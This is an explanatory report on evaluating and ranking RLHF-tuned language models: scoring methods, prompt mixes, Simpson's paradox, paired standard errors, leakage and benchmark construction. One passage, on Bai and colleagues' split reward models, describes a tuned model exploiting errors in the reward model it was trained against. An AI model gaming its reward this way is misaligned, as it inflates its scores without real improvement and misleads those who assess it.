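# How to rank RLHF-tuned language models, and how the choice of evaluation prompts changes the ranking

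## What is compared when RLHF-tuned models are ranked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Developers now have several training methods for this purpose. To compare them, they give the resulting models a list of prompts (the prompt set), score the answers and rank the models by score. The ranking can depend heavily on which prompts are on the list.

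A method here means a training recipe. Running the recipe once produces one model, and developers usually save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. Each score measures one checkpoint, but published tables often label each row with a method's name, so readers can easily mistake a result about one checkpoint for a result about the recipe.

### How developers tune the models

After pretraining on web text, a language model only continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in two sentences and stops. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in teaching a pretrained model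 to answer this way. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT of InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for later work.

Example answers show the model what to write but not which of two passable answers is better, so developers also collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred and σ is the logistic function, which turns any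 number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength scores from pairwise contests. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the scores have no natural zero.

In the reinforcement learning step, the SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tuned model and the SFT model. This divergence measures how much the two models differ in the answers they tend to give. The penalty keeps the tuned model close to the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

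Four methods matter most for the comparisons discussed later:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of the InstructGPT recipe. It limits how far each update can move the model, and it trains an extra network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect; Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe it as unstable and sensitive to its settings.
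- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. It trains on the preference pairs directly, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to a fixed reference model that is normally the SFT model.
- SimPO is a variant of DPO from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. It drops the reference model, works with the average log probability per token of an answer, and asks for the preferred answer to lead by a set margin.
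- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It keeps the reinforcement learning of PPO but replaces the value model with something cheaper: the model writes several answers to the same question, and an answer counts as good to the extent that its reward exceeds the group's average.

A ranking of "RLHF methods" normally includes DPO and SimPO, although neither is reinforcement learning, because developers use them for the same job and Rafailov and colleagues test DPO directly against PPO.

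GRPO is often used in a different kind of training, without human preferences. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, the questions have known answers and a rule-based program supplies the reward. Lambert treats this as a separate and newer stage of training. Its results are useful for judging RLHF comparisons because the statistics of scoring models on prompts are the same. They apply less well to questions of style, because human readers may give credit for length or formatting and a program that checks a final answer does not. This report labels such evidence "reinforcement learning on checkable answers" below.

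### Three kinds of score

The simplest measure is accuracy on checkable answers, the share of prompts on which the model gives the known right answer. It needs no second model to compare against and no judge of quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) averaged accuracy over seven test sets and found that, when prompts contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

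Accuracy misses much of what people use language models for, because open-ended tasks have no answer key. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, against about 18% for classification and question answering. Accuracy and human preference can also move in opposite directions. Their PPO training lowered accuracy on SQuAD and DROP, two reading-comprehension test sets, while labelers clearly preferred the tuned models' answers to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from.

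A reward-model score is the average number that a reward model gives to a model's answers. It takes little compute and works for open-ended prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to choose among their SFT checkpoints. But a score of 1.8 is informative only when compared with the score that the same reward model gives another model's answers to the same prompts. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding any amount to the reward, even a different amount for every prompt, doesn't change which answers the reward model predicts people will prefer.

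A worse problem arises when the reward model used for scoring was also used in training. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned language models against one, and scored them with both. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher average scores, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model. A comparison of PPO with DPO that uses PPO's own reward model would therefore tend to overstate PPO's result, since DPO never trains against that reward model.

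The most common score for chat models is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a stated opponent's. The opponent has to be stated because the win rate depends on it. For example, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few examples added to its prompt 71% of the time. For their main comparison, Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with their largest SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the group.

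Their judges were people, but in later work the judge is often another language model, as in two benchmarks that Meng and colleagues use. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, mostly technical, and also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but the opponent is an older version of GPT-4.

The scoring method can change the ranking even when the prompts, opponent and judge are fixed. AlpacaEval 2 includes a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of long answers. Meng and colleagues report that Google's Gemma-2-9B-it leads a SimPO-tuned version of Llama-3-8B by 51.1% to 44.7% on this measure but trails it by 38.1% to 40.5% on the raw win rate. The prompts are identical in both comparisons, so when two leaderboards disagree, it makes sense to check the scoring before blaming the prompts.

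### What a table of scores can support

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites a comparison judged by GPT-4 in which DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%. People could use these numbers to support any of three claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

One claim is that this DPO checkpoint did better than this PPO checkpoint on these prompts. The scores are enough to establish this, because the claim only describes answers that the models have already written and GPT-4 has already judged. A second run of the same test gives somewhat different scores, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Lambert reports a typical spread between runs of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broader knowledge test.

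Someone deciding which checkpoint to release needs to know whether the DPO checkpoint is better on the target distribution, the mix of prompts the ranking is meant to cover, so the test prompts must be sampled from that mix. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know how their models would serve OpenAI's customers, so they tested on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They also suspected that prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change much, but they could easily have done so, in which case the paper should have reported a separate ranking for each population of prompts.

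A win rate measured on a sample of prompts has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. For a win rate p on n independently drawn prompts, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n) if every comparison ends in a win or a loss. A win rate of 60% on 400 prompts thus has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and halving that takes 1,600 prompts. The formula covers only random sampling error. If the prompts come from the wrong population, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the win rate on that population, not on the intended one.

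The most ambitious claim is that DPO yields better models than PPO. Supporting it requires a sample of prompts and several training runs of each method, because rerunning the same recipe with a different random seed gives a different model, sometimes a noticeably better one. With one run per method, testing on ten thousand prompts could show which of the two checkpoints is better without showing whether the method made the difference.

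### Slices, weights and reversals

A slice is a subset of the prompt set defined by a property such as topic, difficulty or language. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors sort customers' prompts by use. Of these prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. The smallest category, extracting information from a passage, made up 1.9%. Bai and colleagues divided prompts more coarsely, into requests for help and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

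The weight of a slice is how much its score counts toward the overall score. If the weights add up to one, the overall score is the sum of each slice's score times its weight. An evaluator who averages over all prompts has also chosen weights, since each slice then counts in proportion to its number of prompts.

The table below uses invented win rates for two models, A and B, against the same opponent with the same judge. The last two columns combine the slices, one with equal weights and the other with writing weighted three times as much as question answering, about the ratio among OpenAI's customers in 2022.

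| Model | Writing | Question answering | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weights 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| B | 54% | 53% | 53.5% | 53.8% |

A leads on writing and B on question answering. B ranks first overall with equal weights, and A ranks first with the customers' weights, although the answers and judgments are the same. A reversal is a change in which of two methods or models ranks higher when the prompts or their weights change. Each overall column is correct for a different target distribution, so a reader who knows which distribution matters to them can pick the column.

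Meng and colleagues tuned the same starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with SimPO and with CPO, another method that trains on preference pairs. SimPO had the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (34.8% to 28.8%), but CPO had the higher one on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 21.0%). The different prompts may have caused this reversal, but the two benchmarks also use different opponents. The CPO model's answers were also about 50% longer on average, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers because it has no length penalty. CPO's 1.6-point lead on Arena-Hard is also smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about 1.8 to 1.9 points for 500 prompts by the formula above. SimPO's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore fairly solid for these two checkpoints, while the order on Arena-Hard could be chance.

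## Whether every method must be scored on the same prompts

Methods can be scored on different prompts as long as the prompts come from the same distribution. Identical prompts are still better when possible, because they make the comparison more precise. If methods get different kinds of prompts, the comparison is biased, and adding more prompts of the same kinds does not remove the bias.

### Same prompts, separate draws and different kinds of prompts

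The simplest design gives every model the same list of prompts. *RAVEC* (2026) compares six methods of reinforcement learning on checkable answers by testing all six models on the same validation questions. An unusually hard question tends to lower all six scores, so it has little effect on the order. To estimate how much the differences between methods depend on which questions happened to be on the list, the researchers redrew the list at random, keeping each question's responses together, and compared the same six trained models on the redrawn lists.

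Suppose an evaluator draws 500 prompts at random from a large pool of customer prompts for model A and another 500 for model B. Each model's average score is an unbiased estimate of its average on the whole pool, so the difference between the two averages is unbiased too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats test questions as random draws from a much larger unseen population. He notes that an analyst can test the difference between two published scores even when the two reports used different random subsets of a benchmark.

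Drawing separate prompts for each model adds noise, because one model may get an easier set by luck. If half of the pool is chat and half is reasoning, and both models score 40 points higher on chat, then chance differences in how many chat prompts each model gets are alone typically enough to shift the gap between their scores by about 1.3 points. Larger draws reduce this error.

Training curves can mislead when methods get different kinds of prompts. Developers often plot the average reward that a model earns during training, but the highest curve may not belong to the best method. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares GRPO with three curricula on prompts with checkable answers. Each curriculum is a schedule that sets how much help from a teacher the model gets with each prompt. Help makes prompts easier and raises the reward, so a curriculum can have a higher training curve than GRPO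 without producing a better model. The paper therefore relies on a shared validation set with no help. By step 1,200, all four methods earned broadly similar rewards on this set, although the curricula reached that level sooner.

Two runs can train on different prompts even when their developers specify the same mixture. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes dynamic sampling, a procedure that discards a prompt if all of the model's answers to it earn the same reward, as happens when the model always solves it or never solves it. If a developer specifies equal parts mathematics and coding, and the model's answers earn mixed rewards on 60% of the mathematics prompts but only 20% of the coding prompts, three quarters of the remaining prompts are mathematics. A method that learned coding faster would end up with a different mixture, so the two runs' average training rewards would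 come from different prompts.

Sometimes researchers cannot tell afterwards whether models were scored on the same prompts. The same paper reports scores for three checkpoints from multilingual training. The researchers evaluated them separately, weeks apart, with the same benchmarks and generation settings, but could not recover the versions of the evaluation software or the identifiers of the samples each checkpoint answered. If the software picked samples at random from the same benchmarks, the scores are comparable but noisier than they had to be. If a software update changed how samples were picked, part of any difference in scores may come from the prompts. Saving a prompt identifier with every score would have shown which prompts the checkpoints shared, with little extra work.

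### How the prompt mix biases the gap

Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates. A country with many old people can have a high overall death rate even if its people are healthy for their age. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two populations' overall death rates into a part due to their death rates at each age and a part due to their age composition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) restates her formula, which applies directly to prompts.

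Let aₖ and bₖ be the scores of models A and B on slice k. Let uₖ be that slice's share of A's prompts and vₖ its share of B's prompts. The overall averages are Σ uₖaₖ and Σ vₖbₖ, and the gap between them is

Σ uₖaₖ − Σ vₖbₖ = Σ ½(uₖ + vₖ)(aₖ − bₖ) + Σ ½(aₖ + bₖ)(uₖ − vₖ)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms in uₖbₖ and vₖaₖ cancel. The sum containing aₖ − bₖ is the part due to the methods. It adds up the differences between the models' scores on each slice, weighted by the slice's average share in the two mixes. The sum containing uₖ − vₖ is the part due to the prompt mix. It is zero if both models get the same mix, or if the average of their two scores is the same on every slice.

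In this invented example, A scores 5 points higher than B on both chat and reasoning prompts, but A answers mostly reasoning prompts and B mostly chat prompts.

| Model | Score on chat | Score on reasoning | Share of chat in its prompts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 20% | 48 |
| B | 75 | 35 | 80% | 67 |

A's average is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48, and B's is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35 = 67, so A trails by 19 points. That gap is the sum of a part due to the methods and a part due to the prompt mix. A scores 5 points higher on each slice, and each slice's average share is one half, so the methods contribute 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = +5. The two methods' mean scores on the slices are 77.5 and 37.5, so the prompt mix contributes 77.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 37.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −24.

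This calculation doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so a bigger test would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If the scores are accuracies and each model answers 500 prompts, the gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and B's lead is about six times that. With 50,000 prompts each, B's lead would be about sixty times its standard error.

The part due to the methods has a single value here because A's lead is the same on both slices. If A scored 50 on reasoning instead of 40, it would lead by 5 points on chat and 15 on reasoning. The part due to the methods would then be 10 points with average shares, 13 with A's shares and 7 with B's. Which number to use depends on the mix of prompts the evaluator cares about. Kitagawa also had a version with a separate term for the interaction between rates and composition, but adding that term does not settle the choice.

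When a publication gives scores by slice, a reader can often remove the bias by applying the same weights to both models, which demographers call standardization. With equal weights in the original example, A scores 60 and B scores 55. This calculation does not require access to individual answers, but it corrects only for the recorded slices. If A's reasoning prompts were competition problems and B's were school arithmetic, their reasoning scores would not be comparable, and reweighting chat and reasoning would not fix that.

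### Simpson's paradox

A is better on both slices but worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it around 1900. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), the statistician Colin Blyth named it in 1972.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) presents Simpson's own example, which concerns a medical treatment. About 61% of treated men recovered, against 57% of untreated men, and about 44% of treated women, against 40% of untreated women. Yet overall, exactly half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. The treatment's advantage disappears in the totals because women, who recovered less often than men, made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. In the example of models A and B, the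 difference in composition is large enough to reverse the advantage.

A difference in prompt mix cannot reverse the ranking of A over B if A's worst slice score is above B's best, because a model's overall average always lies between its lowest and highest slice scores. In the example, A's worst score is 40 and B's best is 75, so some pairs of mixes put B ahead.

Such reversals may not be rare in model evaluations. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables contained one. It also notes that this figure is useful only if real data resemble the simulated tables, and model evaluations may not. Models' scores often differ by a few points while scores on different slices differ by tens of points, and in those conditions a moderate difference in prompt mix is enough to reverse a ranking. With the scores in the table above, B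 overtakes A once its share of chat prompts is more than 12.5 percentage points higher than A's.

### Why shared prompts and weights prevent it

Suppose now that both models answer the same prompts and that the evaluator applies the same weight wₖ to slice k for both. The weights are not negative and add up to one. Each overall score is a weighted average of per-prompt scores, so

overall score of A − overall score of B = Σ wₖaₖ − Σ wₖbₖ = Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

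If A is ahead on every slice, every aₖ − bₖ is positive. The overall difference between A and B is a weighted sum of these differences, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, so it is positive too. A is therefore ahead overall, and Simpson's paradox cannot occur. This holds for accuracy, average reward-model scores and win rates against one fixed opponent, as long as both models are scored with the same weights.

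If each model leads on some slices, the ranking can still depend on the weight given to each slice, as in the earlier example of writing and question answering.

Drawing a separate random sample of prompts for each model gives almost the same protection as using the same prompts, because both models get the same mix on average and the actual shares differ little in large samples. An evaluator can remove the remaining difference by fixing the number of prompts per slice before drawing.

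The proof requires the overall score to be an average over slices, with the same weights for every model. Some popular scores don't meet this condition, including F1, which evaluators use for classifiers such as a model that flags harmful requests. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of the number of requests flagged and the number that are harmful. Because the denominator includes the model's own flags, a model that flags more requests on a slice gives that slice more weight in its pooled F1. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* discusses such reversals between a metric averaged over parts of the data and the same metric computed on all the data.

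The table below shows one with invented numbers. Both models see the same requests, and each slice contains 100 harmful ones.

| Model | Slice 1: correct flags / all flags | Slice 1: F1 | Slice 2: correct flags / all flags | Slice 2: F1 | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 60 | 0.75 | 50 / 200 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| B | 100 / 170 | 0.74 | 20 / 25 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A has the higher F1 on each slice, but B has the higher F1 overall. An equally weighted average of the two slice scores would put A ahead, because the proof applies to that average.

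Bradley-Terry strengths are the other important exception. Evaluators fit them to all the recorded contests together instead of averaging strengths across slices. Suppose A beats a common opponent on 90% of chat prompts and 50% of reasoning prompts, while B beats it on 50% and 10%. On the logarithmic scale that leaderboards normally use, a model's lead over an opponent is the logarithm of its ratio of wins to losses, known as the log odds. A is then 2.2 ahead of B on each slice. Pooling equal numbers of prompts gives win rates of 70% and 30%, and A's lead over B falls to 1.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good and Mittal proved in 1987 that giving both models the same mix of prompts prevents this for plain differences in win rates but not for log odds.

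In that example A still ranks first. The order is also safe if every pair of models meets equally often on every slice, because the fitted order is then the order of total wins. Real leaderboards rarely have such a balanced schedule. On the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), users type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one. The two models in a contest answer the same prompt, but other pairs get other prompts.

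*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates a ranking in which the prompts change over time. Four models, A to D, compete on two types of task. B beats D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 contests come mainly from the first type, and the next 1,000 shift toward the second. In one version all four models compete throughout, and in the other D drops out halfway. When D drops out, B and C place higher in the Bradley-Terry ranking than they do in the full competition, and A and D place lower. B keeps its early wins over D and avoids the later contests against D, most of which it would have lost.

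The researchers chose the win probabilities, so the simulation shows that a ranking can go wrong, but not how far the real leaderboard was off. Both of the simulated conditions did occur on Chatbot Arena, though. The share of English prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and the researchers counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped sampling without announcing it. A model that left early was scored mainly on the older mix of prompts.

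### How much precision shared prompts add

Shared prompts also reduce noise in the comparison, even when separate random draws would be unbiased. Some prompts are hard for nearly every model and others are easy. When two models answer the same prompts, this common variation cancels in the difference between their scores.

For separate draws, Miller gives the standard error of the gap as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two averages. For shared prompts, he recommends working with the paired difference dᵢ, which is A's score on prompt i minus B's score on the same prompt. If d̄ is the average of these differences over n prompts, the standard error of the gap is

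SE_paired = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

If models A and B answer the same 500 prompts, and A gets 300 right while B gets 280, A leads by 60% to 56%.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| A wrong | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 280 | 220 | 500 |

An analyst who has only the two percentages must treat them as separate samples. The standard errors are √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500) = 2.19 points for A and √(0.56 × 0.44 / 500) = 2.22 points for B, which combine to 3.1 points. Dividing the 4-point gap by this combined error gives a z-score of about 1.3. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so the two models are indistinguishable on this analysis. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −2 to +10 points.

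The individual results show that the models disagree on only 80 prompts. The paired difference is +1 on 50 prompts, −1 on 30 and 0 on the remaining 420. Its average is 0.04 and its variance is about 80/500 − 0.04² = 0.158. The standard error is √(0.158/500), or 1.8 points, and the z-score is about 2.2. The confidence interval now runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. The lead of A's checkpoint is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts the evaluator drew, but it could still be too small to matter in practice.

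Scoring every model on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. With separate draws, the evaluator would need a little over 1,500 prompts for each model to reach a standard error of 1.8 points.

Pairing helps more when the models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Miller also writes the paired standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. In the example, r is about 0.67. If r were zero, pairing would not change the standard error, and if r were negative, pairing would increase it. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and therefore calls the gain "free". Two RLHF-tuned versions of the same starting model should usually have more strongly correlated scores than unrelated models, since they share most of their knowledge, which makes pairing especially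 useful for comparing tuning methods.

Readers can use the correlation formula only if a published table includes r, and most tables do not. Miller asks researchers to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation for every pair of models they compare. Without these, readers must use the unpaired standard error, which is too large whenever r is positive. In the 500-prompt example, they would wrongly conclude that the data cannot separate the models.

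### When the shared set favours one method

Even when every model gets the same prompts, the comparison can favor a method whose training data resembles those prompts more closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tests this by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, with identical setups except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. It then compares each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, which also come from Chatbot Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

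The Arena-Hard win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the same models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The shared prompts made the Arena-Hard comparison precise, and the gain is real for anyone whose users write like Chatbot Arena's users, but it would be misleading as a measure of general quality. MMLU is a weak check on general quality, though, because it consists of multiple-choice questions. The model with 70% Arena data may well have become better at open-ended chat outside Chatbot Arena without any change in its MMLU score.

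If the shared prompts don't cover a method's purpose, such as medical advice, it is better to add medical prompts and have every model answer them along with the Arena ones than to give that method its own test. With separate tests, the gap between methods would again be partly due to the prompt mix, and a high score could come from either a good method or an easy test. Ouyang and colleagues' second test, on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, took the same approach of adding shared prompts.

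Giving every model the same prompts removes the bias that comes from testing them differently, but it does not make those prompts representative of what people will ask. Neither does using a large number of prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 votes from LMArena and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, a mix much better suited to testing a coding assistant than a general one.

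## Choosing the prompts, the slices and their weights

The evaluator has to choose which prompts all the models will answer. It helps to name the target distribution first, then draw prompts from it, remove any that leaked into training, define the slices and set their weights, in that order. The evaluator should finish these steps before seeing any scores.

### Naming the target distribution

A useful definition covers the users, the languages, the period and the kind of conversation. "First messages in English that paying customers sent to our coding assistant in the first half of 2026" is specific enough to sample from, unlike "general ability". The definition should also specify whether prompts or users count equally. If 5% of users send half of the prompts, they determine half of the score in a random sample of prompts, but only 5% in a sample with one prompt per user.

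A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its mix of prompts. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used a language model to label test questions by subject. Chatbot Arena, MixEval and MMLU all serve as tests of general ability, but humanities and social science made up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half in the other two. MMLU's Korean counterpart is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a gap between a model's English and Korean scores may come from the difference in subjects.

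The same researchers assembled a test for an English legal chatbot, with questions that required legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 came first and the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct second. On a general test balanced across subjects, their order was reversed. The two models were neighbors in both rankings, so the difference may be small, but a law firm choosing between them by the general test would have picked the larger one.

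### Drawing the prompts

The best source is usually a random sample from a log of real prompts sent by the target population. Any filter changes the population that the sample represents. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built part of a benchmark from 50,000 Chatbot Arena contests, after removing duplicates, personal information and conversations that a moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful. These steps are sensible before publishing data, but the remaining prompts can't be used to measure how models handle harmful requests. Removing duplicates also reduces the influence of the most common requests, unless the evaluator weights each remaining prompt by the number of times users sent it.

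Logs often contain several prompts from one person or conversation, and these provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. When he accounted for this grouping, the standard error was about three times as large as the usual formula gives. An evaluator can draw one prompt per user, if that fits the target distribution, or group the prompts by user when computing the standard error.

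### Keeping out leaked prompts

A prompt has leaked if it appeared in a model's training data, whether for pretraining, SFT, preference pairs or the reinforcement learning step. Leakage into the reward model's training data matters too, because PPO then uses a reward model trained on which answers to the test prompts people prefer.

Leakage distorts a ranking most when it affects one method more than another. Suppose 10% of the test prompts appear in method A's preference data but not in method B's, and training on them raises A's accuracy on those prompts from 60% to 90%. A's overall score then rises by 3 points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

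Frick and colleagues tuned nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, each on the preferences of a different reward model. Their training set and their benchmark both took some questions from MMLU-Pro and MATH, but they made sure that no question appeared in both. They then ranked the tuned models by users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The users wrote their prompts after training had finished, so the models can have seen few of them before.

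Leakage from pretraining is harder to rule out. Two methods that start from the same pretrained model have the same leakage, so the difference between their scores cancels much of its effect. But leakage can still hide a real difference by pushing both scores toward 100%. If the pretraining data are public, evaluators can search them for long word sequences from the test prompts, but this misses paraphrases and translations. If the data are private, evaluators can compare scores on prompts written before and after the data were collected. A sharp drop on the newer prompts suggests leakage, unless those prompts are harder.

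Information about the test can also leak through developers' decisions. If a developer picks the best of 20 equally good checkpoints by their win rates on the same 500 prompts, luck raises the winner's score by up to about 4 points on average. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same problem in research fields that reuse one test set for years. In theory, enough reuse makes the scores meaningless, but the paper cites a study of machine-learning competitions that found no significant such effect. Picking checkpoints on a separate set of prompts avoids the problem.

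### Defining slices by the prompt

A slice should depend only on properties of the prompt, such as its language or whether it asks for code. Suppose an evaluator instead makes a slice of answers over 500 words. If A exceeds 500 words only on hard prompts and B does on nearly all prompts, A's slice contains harder prompts than B's, and the comparison has the bias from unequal prompt mixes described above. Selecting prompts by the length of A's answers alone would give both models the same prompts but would not make the slice fair. If A rambles when it doesn't know the answer, the slice would consist largely of A's failures.

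*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of slicing prompts by skill. Its 1,740 prompts came from 122 datasets, and GPT-4 labelled each with a subject domain, one of five difficulty levels and the three skills most needed to answer it. The twelve skills included logical correctness, factuality and readability. GPT-4 chose each prompt's skills from the prompt and a reference answer, without seeing the tested models' answers. On a sample of 200 prompts, people accepted 95% of its skill labels and 81% of its domain labels.

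The labels make visible differences that an overall score would hide. Among four proprietary models of the time, Claude did best on every skill in a group called problem handling, which included comprehension and completeness, while GPT-3.5 did best on logic and background knowledge. These results depend on the scoring method as well as the choice of prompts, because the judge rated each answer separately for each skill. The same answer could score high on readability and low on factuality.

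FLASK assigns each prompt three skills, so its skill slices overlap. Overlapping slices are fine for reporting scores by slice, but in a weighted total some prompts would count several times. For the total, the evaluator should assign each prompt to exactly one slice. The slices should also not be too small. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* merged categories with fewer than 80 questions into a miscellaneous group.

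The difficulty assigned to a prompt should be independent of whether the candidate models fail on it. Ye and colleagues defined difficulty by the knowledge a prompt requires, from simple everyday knowledge to expert knowledge.

### Filtering prompts by a candidate's results

Developers often drop prompts that a current model already answers well, because easy prompts seem a waste of money. If that model is one of the candidates, the filter biases the ranking against it.

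Suppose methods A and B each solve 60% of the prompts. Both solve the same 50%, each solves another 10% that the other doesn't, and neither solves the remaining 30%.

| | Share of all prompts | After dropping every prompt A solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 50% | dropped |
| Only A solves | 10% | dropped |
| Only B solves | 10% | 25% |
| Neither solves | 30% | 75% |

A now scores 0% and B scores 25%, although they were equally good on the full set. Dropping every prompt B solved instead would give the opposite result. If A answers the remaining prompts again, it will probably solve a few that it missed by bad luck, but it will still be at a disadvantage.

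Dropping only the prompts that both methods solve is safer. Those prompts add nothing to the difference between A and B, so their order stays the same. Any gap looks larger, though, because the same difference is divided by fewer prompts. A third method can still gain an unfair advantage. Suppose C also solves 60% of all prompts, but all three methods solve only 40% of them. After the filter, A and B each score 20% and C scores 40%.

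An evaluator who wants to select prompts based on models' results can use results from models that aren't being ranked. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, split the developers of several thousand models in half. They selected questions using the results of one half's models, ranked the other half's models on those questions, and then swapped the halves. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that a language model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This was fair because the filter used only the results of the language models that wrote the answers, not those of the reward models being ranked.

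### Benchmarks built to separate models

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) also selected the prompts for their benchmark, Arena-Hard, but based on the prompts' qualities rather than on which model won. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with several turns, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

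They did this to get a benchmark that could tell models apart. In the three pairs of models they examined, the win rates became easier to separate as the prompts' quality scores rose. On Arena-Hard, 87.4% of pairs among 20 well-known models had non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older set of chat questions.

As a result, an Arena-Hard win rate does not estimate how often Chatbot Arena's users would prefer a model. The benchmark leaves out most simple requests and gives a topic that thousands of users ask about the same weight as a rare one. A 10-point lead on Arena-Hard probably corresponds to a smaller lead on ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favor technical subjects.

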